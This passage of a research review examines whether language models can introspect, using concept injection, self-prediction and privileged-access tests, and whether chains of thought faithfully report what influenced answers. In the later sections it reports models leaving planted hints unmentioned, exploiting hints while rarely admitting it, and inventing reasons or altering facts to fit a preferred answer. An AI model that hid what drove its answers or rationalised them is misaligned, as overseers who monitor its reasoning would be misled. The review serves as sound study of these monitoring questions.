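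In a later experiment, models had to locate an injection instead of naming it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed three smaller models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models located the injection in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers had selected the concepts on which each model did best in earlier trials, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary words. The models also varied in how often they reported a position when there was no injection. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 87% of such trials when the digits were in shuffled order.

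Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. A model can apparently report that its state has changed, and where, without naming the concept.

### Training a model to say yes or no

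What a model says about an injection depends heavily on post-training, the training that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often when no vector had been injected (42.3%) as when one had. Macar and colleagues also examined successive versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Training on examples of good answers did not help it distinguish the two cases. It first did so after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

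Post-training also seems to make models less likely to report what they detect. Macar and colleagues took a direction associated with refusing requests out of Gemma's hidden states. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%. The logit lens gives similar evidence in other models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" could come close to 100% in layers 58 to 62 of their 32B model and then drop before the output. A model's "no" is therefore poor evidence that it didn't detect the injection internally.

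A greater tendency to answer yes is a drawback when injections are rare. If researchers injected a concept in half of all trials, about 90% of the altered Gemma's claims to detect one would be correct. If they did so in one trial in a hundred, only about 8% would be correct, because false alarms from the other 99 trials would outnumber the true reports.

Direct training can improve detection without this drawback, at least in the laboratory. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that raised Gemma's detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms, when they added it to every trial. They think it mainly makes the model more assertive about a signal it already has. They also report that Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training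 set. That training also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### What a correct "apple" would show

"Apple" was not among the 821 concepts. If it had been, Qwen would probably have named it correctly in many trials just by making its usual guess. A correct answer is evidence of access to the hidden state only if the model gives that answer more often when the concept is present. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call lift:

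lift(c) = P(model chooses c | c injected) / P(model chooses c).

With the explanatory document, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of trials where that concept was injected, but also in 43% of all trials, a lift of 2.3. It chose "love" in 38.9% of trials where love was injected and in 4.8% of all trials, a lift of 8.1. An answer of "love" is therefore stronger evidence that the concept was injected, even though the model identified love less often.

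Even an answer of "apple" with high lift would show only that the model can match a word to a vector that researchers computed from prompts containing that word. Lindsey acknowledges that a concept vector may have other meanings for the model. When he injected random vectors, Opus 4.1 sometimes claimed to notice such things as a mirror or Pennsylvania, but these claims could not be checked because the vectors have no known meaning. The experiments also use single concepts, whereas the accounts agent's report concerns a whole thought, that the ledger showed no payment. Lindsey leaves the question of whether models can recognise injected statements to future work.

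A correct name also would not reveal which objects in the world the state concerned. When the two branches' ledgers return identical records, which ledger the tool is connected to affects neither h nor v in h' = h + αv. So after researchers inject "ledger", the accounts agent could name the concept correctly every time and still be unable to tell the bookkeeper which branch's ledger it had used.

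An externalist might say that the injected "apple" state is about apples, because the vector comes from a word that people have long used for them. A critic could answer that a researcher's arithmetic produced the state on this occasion, not an apple or any mention of one. The model's answer would be "apple" in either case, so it can't settle which of them is right.

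## Does a model know its own states better than an outside observer does?

When researchers inject "bread" into a model's hidden state, the prompt contains no clue to the word. Most of a model's reports about itself lack this safeguard. Suppose an accounts agent says it marked account 4417 overdue because the ledger showed no payment. The request, the record and the mark all appear in the transcript, so a second model that read it would probably give the same explanation and be right about as often. The accuracy of the agent's report is therefore not evidence that the agent consulted its own state.

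### The privileged-access criterion

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a sleeping patient. An experimenter takes the patient's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer, and he correctly says that he has a fever. The fever caused his report through the thermometer reading, so the report meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, even though anyone else who looked at the thermometer could have said the same.

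Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. A process counts as introspection only if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge of the case could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with the model's weights and unlimited computing power could work out everything the model computes. Introspection can still be fallible under this definition, as long as it is more reliable than the outsider's method.

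They applied the test to Comșa and Shanahan's example, in which a model judges its own temperature setting from a sentence it has written. Four newer models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. The researchers then asked models to judge sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures. The models that had written the sentences did no better than other models shown the same sentence and prompt, and none did better than chance.

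This undermines most of the original example. But it is limited evidence about introspection in general, because a model has no internal access to its temperature, as Comșa and Shanahan had acknowledged.

For labels that researchers derive from a hidden state, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, state the condition mathematically. Let t be the text, h(t) the hidden state the model computes from it, and y(t) the label. I is again mutual information. Predicting the label tests privileged access only if

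I(t; y(t)) is low and I(h(t); y(t)) is high.

The label must be predictable from the hidden state but not from the text. No ordinary label could literally meet this condition, because the text and the weights together determine the hidden state and therefore the label. Singh and colleagues explain that the hidden state cannot contain more about the text than the text does. It can only show how these particular weights processed the text. The condition makes sense if it applies to an observer who has the text but cannot repeat the model's computation.

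### Models that predict their own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers gave a model a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and asked it to predict, without a chain of thought, the second character of its response. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model were only learning patterns from these examples, the second should have predicted it equally well.

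| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

These figures come from tasks of a kind the models had not seen in this training. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More examples would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

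Two further experiments support the result. In one, models predicted the probabilities of their own answers. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". Training on its own behaviour reduced Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training to predict another model left an error of 21.3. The training examples showed only the most likely answer, so the models could not have copied the probabilities from them.

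In the other experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This failure matters more in practice than success at predicting the second character of an answer, because supervisors want to know in advance whether a model abandons its answers under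 pressure.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then working out that answer's second character. This would explain why models have trouble making predictions about their long outputs, which they cannot compute in one pass through their layers. If so, the model's advantage may come from having the weights that produce the answer, without any separate ability to observe its states.

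It is unclear whether this result meets Song and colleagues' criterion for privileged access. They cite it as evidence of such access, but when they discuss temperature, they let the third party prompt the model and inspect its output. A third party who did that here could read the second character, probably more reliably than the model predicts it and with little computation. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what the model would do can run it.

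### Judgments about English

A model might also predict itself better than another model does just because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to rule out this explanation by including very similar models among the 21 open models they tested, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

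They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure was

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence as a string of words. For the other measure, M, they asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its M should match its own D more closely than it matches the D of a near-twin.

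The researchers analysed 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between M and D was weak, never above 0.25 even within a single model. More similar models tended to match each other better, but being the same model gave no further benefit. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words so that shared right answers could not hide a model's knowledge of itself.

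These are first-order questions about English, so a model can answer them from what it has learned about grammar and has no particular reason to consult the probabilities it would give the sentences. The study is good evidence that such judgments do not reveal a model's probabilities, which matters to linguists who use the judgments to infer them. It is weaker evidence that a model could not report its probabilities if asked. It also conflicts less with Binder and colleagues' result than its title suggests, because Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly before they were trained to do so, and Song and colleagues did not train theirs.

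### Labels drawn from hidden states

In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues asked models to predict labels taken from their own activations. They ran short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", through a model and trained a classifier on the activations to tell ethical violations from harmless acts. They then turned the classifier's output into labels, showed the model some labelled sentences, and asked it to label a new one. Models scored well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their activations.

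Singh and colleagues object that these labels largely coincide with whether the act was wrong, which anyone can judge by reading the sentence. To separate the two, they shuffled the ethical labels at random before training the classifier, so that it still measured a real feature of the hidden state, but one unrelated to ethics. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to that of always giving the most common label.

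Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels based on the directions in which hidden states vary most. These directions have no obvious meaning, so the labels seem less open to the objection. Singh and colleagues tested these labels with simple classifiers that received only layer-0 vectors, which represent the input's words before any layer has processed them. The classifiers generally matched or exceeded the models' accuracy, so a model could have succeeded without using any later hidden state.

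The shuffled labels show that the meaning of the sentences can explain the models' success, but not that the models are unable to read their hidden states. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so an arbitrary direction would be hard to learn from at most 499 examples, even with perfect access to the state.

### Changed prompts and changed hidden states

Concept injection avoids the problem of informative text, and Lederman and Mahowald credit Lindsey with using it to demonstrate privileged access. Singh and colleagues agree that his design meets the condition for privileged access, but they suspect that models detect anything unusual rather than recognising that someone has altered their hidden state.

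They tested this by adding trials in which they left the hidden state alone and put an instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer only that someone had injected a thought or had done nothing, they behaved much as Lindsey's Claude models had, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But the models also reported injected thoughts when the researchers had changed only the prompt.

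The researchers then gave the models a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Gemma mostly said that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5 72B, which had almost never reported an injection in the two-answer version, reported interference of either kind in at most 7.7% of the relevant trials. None of the models could reliably tell a changed prompt from a changed hidden state.

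Two features of the experiment limit what it can show. The researchers reported results for the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best. For Llama, that was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's best results came from about two-thirds of the way through the model. A vector added near the start passes through almost all the processing that an unusual input does, so it should be particularly hard to distinguish from one. Singh and colleagues concede that for any injected hidden state, some prompt could probably produce a similar one, and that distinguishing them in general may be impossible.

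The other feature is that an outsider could have identified the manipulated prompts by reading them. A model that fails to do so may be having trouble with the instructions for some reason unrelated to introspection, and the models' answers did vary with the wording.

Even so, the experiment weakens the common inference that a model that says "I detect an injected thought" has recognized the change as internal. The model may only be responding correctly to something unusual. Whether this is true of the Claude models in Lindsey's study remains an open question, because outsiders cannot inject vectors into them.

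### Can a model control a hidden state it cannot see in the text?

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could change their own activations when asked. But a model told to imitate examples labeled "moral" can write a kind sentence, and that sentence will itself shift the activations in the moral direction. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, prevented this by making the model write the same sentence every time.

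Their method resembles neurofeedback in people, in which a participant tries to enlarge a circle on a screen without being told that its size depends on a particular pattern of brain activity. In the model's version, a classifier scores the hidden state from 0 to 100 after each sentence. The model receives only the score and the instruction to maximise it. One condition rewards a property such as positive sentiment, another rewards its opposite, and a control condition gives random scores. Each session lasts 50 turns.

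On sentences with neutral sentiment, the middle layers of the four models became more positive in all three conditions, even when the score rewarded negativity. Across all the experiments, the researchers made 120 comparisons between rewarding a property and rewarding its opposite, using either the hidden state or the model's own judgment of the sentence. The property was significantly stronger when rewarded in 45 of them, including 24 for sentiment and only eight for the true-or-false statements. Qwen3 8B had 19 significant results out of 30, but the larger Qwen3 32B had only six. All the effects were small.

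Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain all 45. But the scores may have influenced the models directly, in which case the results wouldn't show that the models were controlling their hidden states. Suppose a sentence already registers as 70 for positivity. The model would receive scores around 70 when positivity is rewarded and around 30 when negativity is rewarded, and a run of good scores might itself make the hidden state more positive. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit the concentration of results in the sentiment task.

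The researchers note that failing this test does not prove that models can't report their own states. The test also involves control, and a model could be able to report a state that it can't control, just as people can know they are nervous without being able to stop.

### Information that only one model has

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a model's hidden states contain information an outsider lacks. Using three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's own hidden states, and others used the hidden states of other models reading the same question.

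Ashuach and colleagues found that, on the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states usually predicted whether it would answer correctly no better than another model's did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a hidden state that predicts Gemma's failure is also a good predictor of Llama's. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own hidden states were better predictors by about 5%. This advantage held for all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but the researchers found none in mathematics.

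The difference between subjects is plausible because whether a model can name a novel's author depends on what it retained from training, while anyone who reads a sum can see how hard it is. The advantage also grew in later layers, which Ashuach and colleagues link to the retrieval of stored facts.

The selection of questions may exaggerate the advantage. On these questions, the first model fails whenever the other succeeds, so any sign in the other model's hidden states that it will succeed is misleading about the first. But such a sign could mislead only if hidden states contain information specific to one model, so the main conclusion still holds. A larger problem for anyone interested in self-reports is that a classifier made the predictions. The study shows that the model has private information, but not that it can put this information into words.

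In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) tries to teach models to report information about their own computation. Many recent models contain groups of smaller networks called experts, and at each layer a router chooses a few of them to process each token. Geiping asks a model which expert a particular layer ranked highest for a word such as "cat". One Qwen model has 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. The text does not show the answer, but a researcher can look it up in the model's computation. Geiping reports that training enables models to answer these questions, and questions about their next-token probabilities, without affecting their other capabilities.

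To meet Song and colleagues' criterion, a trained model would also have to be more accurate than an observer who had learned which experts usually process which words. They suggest excluding very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, and an expert's number may be one of these. Geiping compares such reports to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, because the state exists whether or not anyone reports it and others can check the report. He does not claim that the reports are introspective.

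This question is of interest partly because Ethan Perez and Robert Long have proposed that training models on self-reports people can check might make their other self-reports more reliable. Related evidence comes from models trained to explain their own internal workings. Singh and colleagues caution that such a model may explain itself better than another model can simply because it is already adapted to its own kind of vectors.

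### How much should "introspection" require?

Comșa and Shanahan chose a lightweight definition of introspection partly to avoid disputed claims about how people introspect. If people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, then a model that infers its state from its own output arguably introspects too. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish also use a broad definition, meant to cover animals and machines. They require a system to represent its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

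Song and colleagues argue from the purpose of introspection. Researchers hope that asking a model will tell them something they could not learn as easily from an external evaluator. This is a strong argument for caring about privileged access, but a weaker one for defining introspection by it. Under that definition, a model could stop introspecting because somebody had invented an easier way to measure its states, even if nothing in the model had changed.

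Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. It also requires a second-order process, which is a separate computation about another of the system's computations. Using hidden states is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on them. Nobody calls it introspection when a model uses its internal representation of sentiment to classify a review as positive.

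Psychologists can find signs of such a process in people. Two people may be equally good at a task while one is much better at judging when she is right, and interfering with some prefrontal areas can impair confidence judgments without affecting performance. Singh and colleagues think researchers would need comparable evidence from inside a model, because behaviour alone cannot show which computation produced it. They regard the gate circuits that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma as a step towards such evidence, but think the circuits could still be doing simple anomaly detection.

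The bookkeeper has little reason to wait for this dispute to end. If the agent tells her something true that she could not learn more easily elsewhere, the report is useful whether or not a second-order process produced it. The stronger requirement, that a second-order process produce the report, matters to someone who wants to know whether the agent monitors its own thinking.

### Reports about things outside the model

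Tests so far mostly concern a model's outputs and activations. The closest to a test involving external objects is by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who studied conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt said, such as a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome. To measure how strongly "Paris" or "Rome" figured in the model's processing, they inserted its hidden states into another prompt and counted how often each name appeared in the continuation. They sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level after seeing 30 examples. They took its success as a sign that it was monitoring its own beliefs.

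Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same levels from the names alone. One classifier received only the layer-0 vectors for the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome"), and another received only those for the two competing answers ("Paris" and "Rome"). With equal numbers of cases at each level, a random guess would be right 33% of the time.

| Model, and the answer whose strength it had to predict | The model itself | Classifier: subject and false answer | Classifier: true and false answers |
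|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

The classifiers had the advantage of learning from 450 cases, so the comparison doesn't show that they are better judges than the models. But the names alone carry enough information to explain the models' modest success. Singh and colleagues suggest that name frequency may be one reason, since models tend to remember facts about common names better.

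The same difficulty affects almost any report about an external object, because someone usually has to describe the object to the model before it can reason about it. Anyone else who reads the transcript can then see the same description.

The mathematics makes the difficulty worse. Let r be the set of records to which the agent's "ledger" tool leads. The connection can affect the agent's hidden state h only through the text t that the tool returns. As long as the weights and the random choice of tokens do not depend on the connection, it follows that

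I(h; r) ≤ I(t; r).

The hidden state therefore cannot contain more information about which ledger the agent used than the text does, and other readers have the text too. When the northern and southern records are identical, neither the hidden state nor the text contains any information about which one the agent used. This follows from how information passes through the model, not from an experiment. Words learned in training are a partial exception, because the weights depend on what people used those words to refer to, but other models trained on the same public text share that advantage.

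An outsider may well know more than the model about the reference claim, since the bookkeeper can ask for the log of the tool's connections.

A model could still have privileged access to how it interpreted an ambiguous phrase. Suppose a company has offices in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a user asks how many holidays "the Cambridge office" has. The model's answer might not reveal which country's calendar it used, but its hidden states could. Researchers could give the same request to several models, establish independently which office each had assumed, and compare each model's report about itself with the other models' guesses about it. They would need requests that different models interpret differently, for the same reason that Ashuach and colleagues needed questions on which models disagreed. Even a model that correctly reported which office it had assumed might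 be wrong about which one the user meant.

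## Does the chain of thought mention what influenced the answer?

An outside reader can see an agent's whole prompt, but not which parts of it affected the answer. If the accounts agent's prompt contains both a payment record and last month's list of late payers, either could have led it to mark account 4417 overdue. The chain of thought might show which one did, and many researchers treat it as if it does. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also regard them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. To test whether this trust is justified, researchers change the prompt and compare the model's behavior with its chain of thought.

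### The hint test

The most common method works as follows.

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model moves from a different answer to the hinted one.
4. They count how many chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

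The hint is an external object in the model's input, so the test measures whether the model names an outside cause of its answer. The accounts example involves the same causal claim, with the list of late payers as the hint. A model can mention a hint just by reading its prompt, but to say correctly that the hint changed its answer, it would also need to know something about its own processing.

Some answers would have changed without the hint. Suppose a model answers 900 questions, never choosing the answer that the hint will suggest. With the hint, it moves to the hinted answer on 240 questions and mentions the hint in 96 of those chains of thought, a rate of 40%. The researchers then repeat the original questions without a hint, and the model moves to the same wrong answers on 40 of them. So the hint probably caused only about 200 of the 240 changes. If S is the number of changes with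 the hint, B the number without it, and M the number of mentions, then

corrected rate = M / (S − B) = 96 / (240 − 40) = 48%.

This formula assumes that the model never mentioned the hint when it changed its answer by chance. If it mentioned the hint in all 40 of those cases, only 56 of the other 200 would contain a mention, and the rate would be 28%. Because those 40 cases can't be identified, the rate could be anywhere from 28% to 48%.

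### What hint tests have found

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases changed models' answers, but their chains of thought rarely mentioned the biases. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of a simple picture in which the question produces the chain of thought, which produces the answer. In that picture, two prompts that lead to much the same reasoning should lead to the same answer. Such prompts led to different answers, so the bias must have affected the answer by some other route.

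Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

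Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 300 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Five kinds of hint changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

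The kind of hint also mattered. The last column of the table gives results from a second method, which searched for keywords and passed the remaining cases to three other models.

| Hint | Content | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
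| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | An answer key appears in tags beside the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to the judge's figures, models acknowledged social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. Young suggests that safety training may encourage them to discuss anything that looks like cheating. Cornish and Rogers found a similar asymmetry in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

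Young did not correct for answers that changed by chance. The models ran at temperature 0, but adding any sentence to a prompt can still change an uncertain answer. A sixth hint, which only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers, which gives a rough estimate of how many changes were accidental. If 186 of the changes under each of the other hints were also accidental, and none of those chains of thought mentioned the hint, the rate for consistency hints would rise from 35.5% to about 50% and the rate for unethical hints from 79.4% to about 84%. The gap would shrink but remain large.

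DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge that accepted more kinds of acknowledgment.

The models' final answers mentioned hints much less often than their chains of thought did. On average, a keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select an answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint there. Whatever the cause, the gap matters in commercial products that hide the raw chain of thought, because users mainly see the final answer, which seldom mentions what influenced it.

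### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. Keyword search alone gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, keyword search with three model judges gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%.

The two methods disagreed more on some types of hint than they did overall. For hints about the professor, the second method found an acknowledgment in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 found none, while the reverse happened only twice. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. With Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth. With the second method, they ranked first and third.

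In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that the answer is indeed B. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because it checked for signs that the model had relied on the hint, and the model presented B as the result of its own analysis.

Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one fits the causal claim better. Apart from the accidental cases, the hint had changed the answer, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The looser reading may be enough for a supervisor who only wants to know whether a professor's opinion was in the prompt. There are no human judgments to check either method against, and neither can show whether the model relied on the hint internally.

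Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. A model's computation takes place across many layers and positions at once, and any account of it in sentences must leave things out. In their view, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. There is some support for this: in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Giving models more compute also made them much more likely to mention the hint.

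The distinction is reasonable, but it helps less when the omitted factor decided the answer, as the list of late payers might have. In that case, a chain of thought that discussed only the ledger would mislead the bookkeeper even if every sentence in it were true.

### Contradictory answers without planted hints

Few real prompts contain a planted wrong answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unmentioned influences in ordinary comparisons. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about subjects such as places, books and films. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other, so a model that gives both the same answer contradicts itself.

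In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example the researchers give, its stated reason was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

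Such a contradiction could be a random error, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for calling a pair unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points over ten attempts at each. Its answers to that whole type of question had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. The question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

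| Model | Pairs classed as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

Some of these pairs probably met the conditions by luck. When the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified. More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, because on some questions it invented reasons for an answer where it had earlier said it lacked the information.

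The models often changed the facts they stated to fit the answer. For instance, they gave the same film different release dates depending on which way round the question was asked. A reader who saw only one response would find a plausible argument and no sign that anything was wrong.

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean towards an answer and then reason to justify it. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. In that case the chain of thought would be faithful, since the model really would have used the wrong date. But they could partly predict the leaning from the hidden state before the reasoning began. This makes rationalisation more likely but does not exclude faulty recall, since a model might have both problems.

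### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Another kind of experiment tests whether the chain of thought affects the answer, regardless of what it mentions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as it does after all ten, the other eight are probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote them after the conclusion was settled.

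Lanham and colleagues caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, because a model might settle on an answer internally and then describe its reasons correctly. Reasoning that affects the answer can also be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness tend to occur on different questions. Unfaithfulness was more common when the model's initial belief was weak, while a model with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

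In corruption tests, researchers put errors into part of a chain of thought and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Suppose the agent's chain of thought adds three invoices to get 4,200 and then subtracts a payment. If changing the sum to 4,300 changes the final balance, the model used that step. If the balance stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error.

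Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that many such tests are flawed. Solutions in common sets of mathematics problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of a solution usually corrupts this line too, so a model that just copies the line will get the problem wrong. The researcher may then conclude that the last steps of the calculation mattered most, even though the model did not use the calculation.

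When Garcia corrupted the last third of solutions to grade-school problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell by 76 percentage points. It fell by only 4 points when Garcia removed the answer line first. Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of problems each model got right.

| Model | Both correct | Wrong steps, correct answer line | Correct steps, wrong answer line | Both wrong |
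|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 95% | 40% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 98.7% | 35.3% | 4.7% |

The answer line mattered far more than the steps, though correct steps somewhat reduced the effect of a wrong line. On another set of synthetic problems, where the early steps set up the quantities and the last ones did not state the answer, the early steps mattered more. Corrupting the first third reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3.3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%.

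This is a convincing criticism of corruption tests on small models, but it may apply less to large ones. When the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so in only 1%. Garcia also gave the models finished solutions to read. A model that copies the last line of someone else's solution may still depend on its own steps when it writes one, and the models in the study settled on an answer early in their own reasoning less than 5% of the time.

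Garcia recommends first checking that the model cannot answer without the chain of thought. If it can, corrupting the chain of thought would not change the answer, whether or not the model normally relies on it. Garcia then recommends recording where the answer appears in the text and corrupting each part in turn.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations while the models were still writing. The classifiers could predict the answers much earlier than a second model that read only the chain of thought, especially on easy MMLU questions that mostly require recall. The models had become confident in an answer but kept writing without revealing it. Stopping them at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy.

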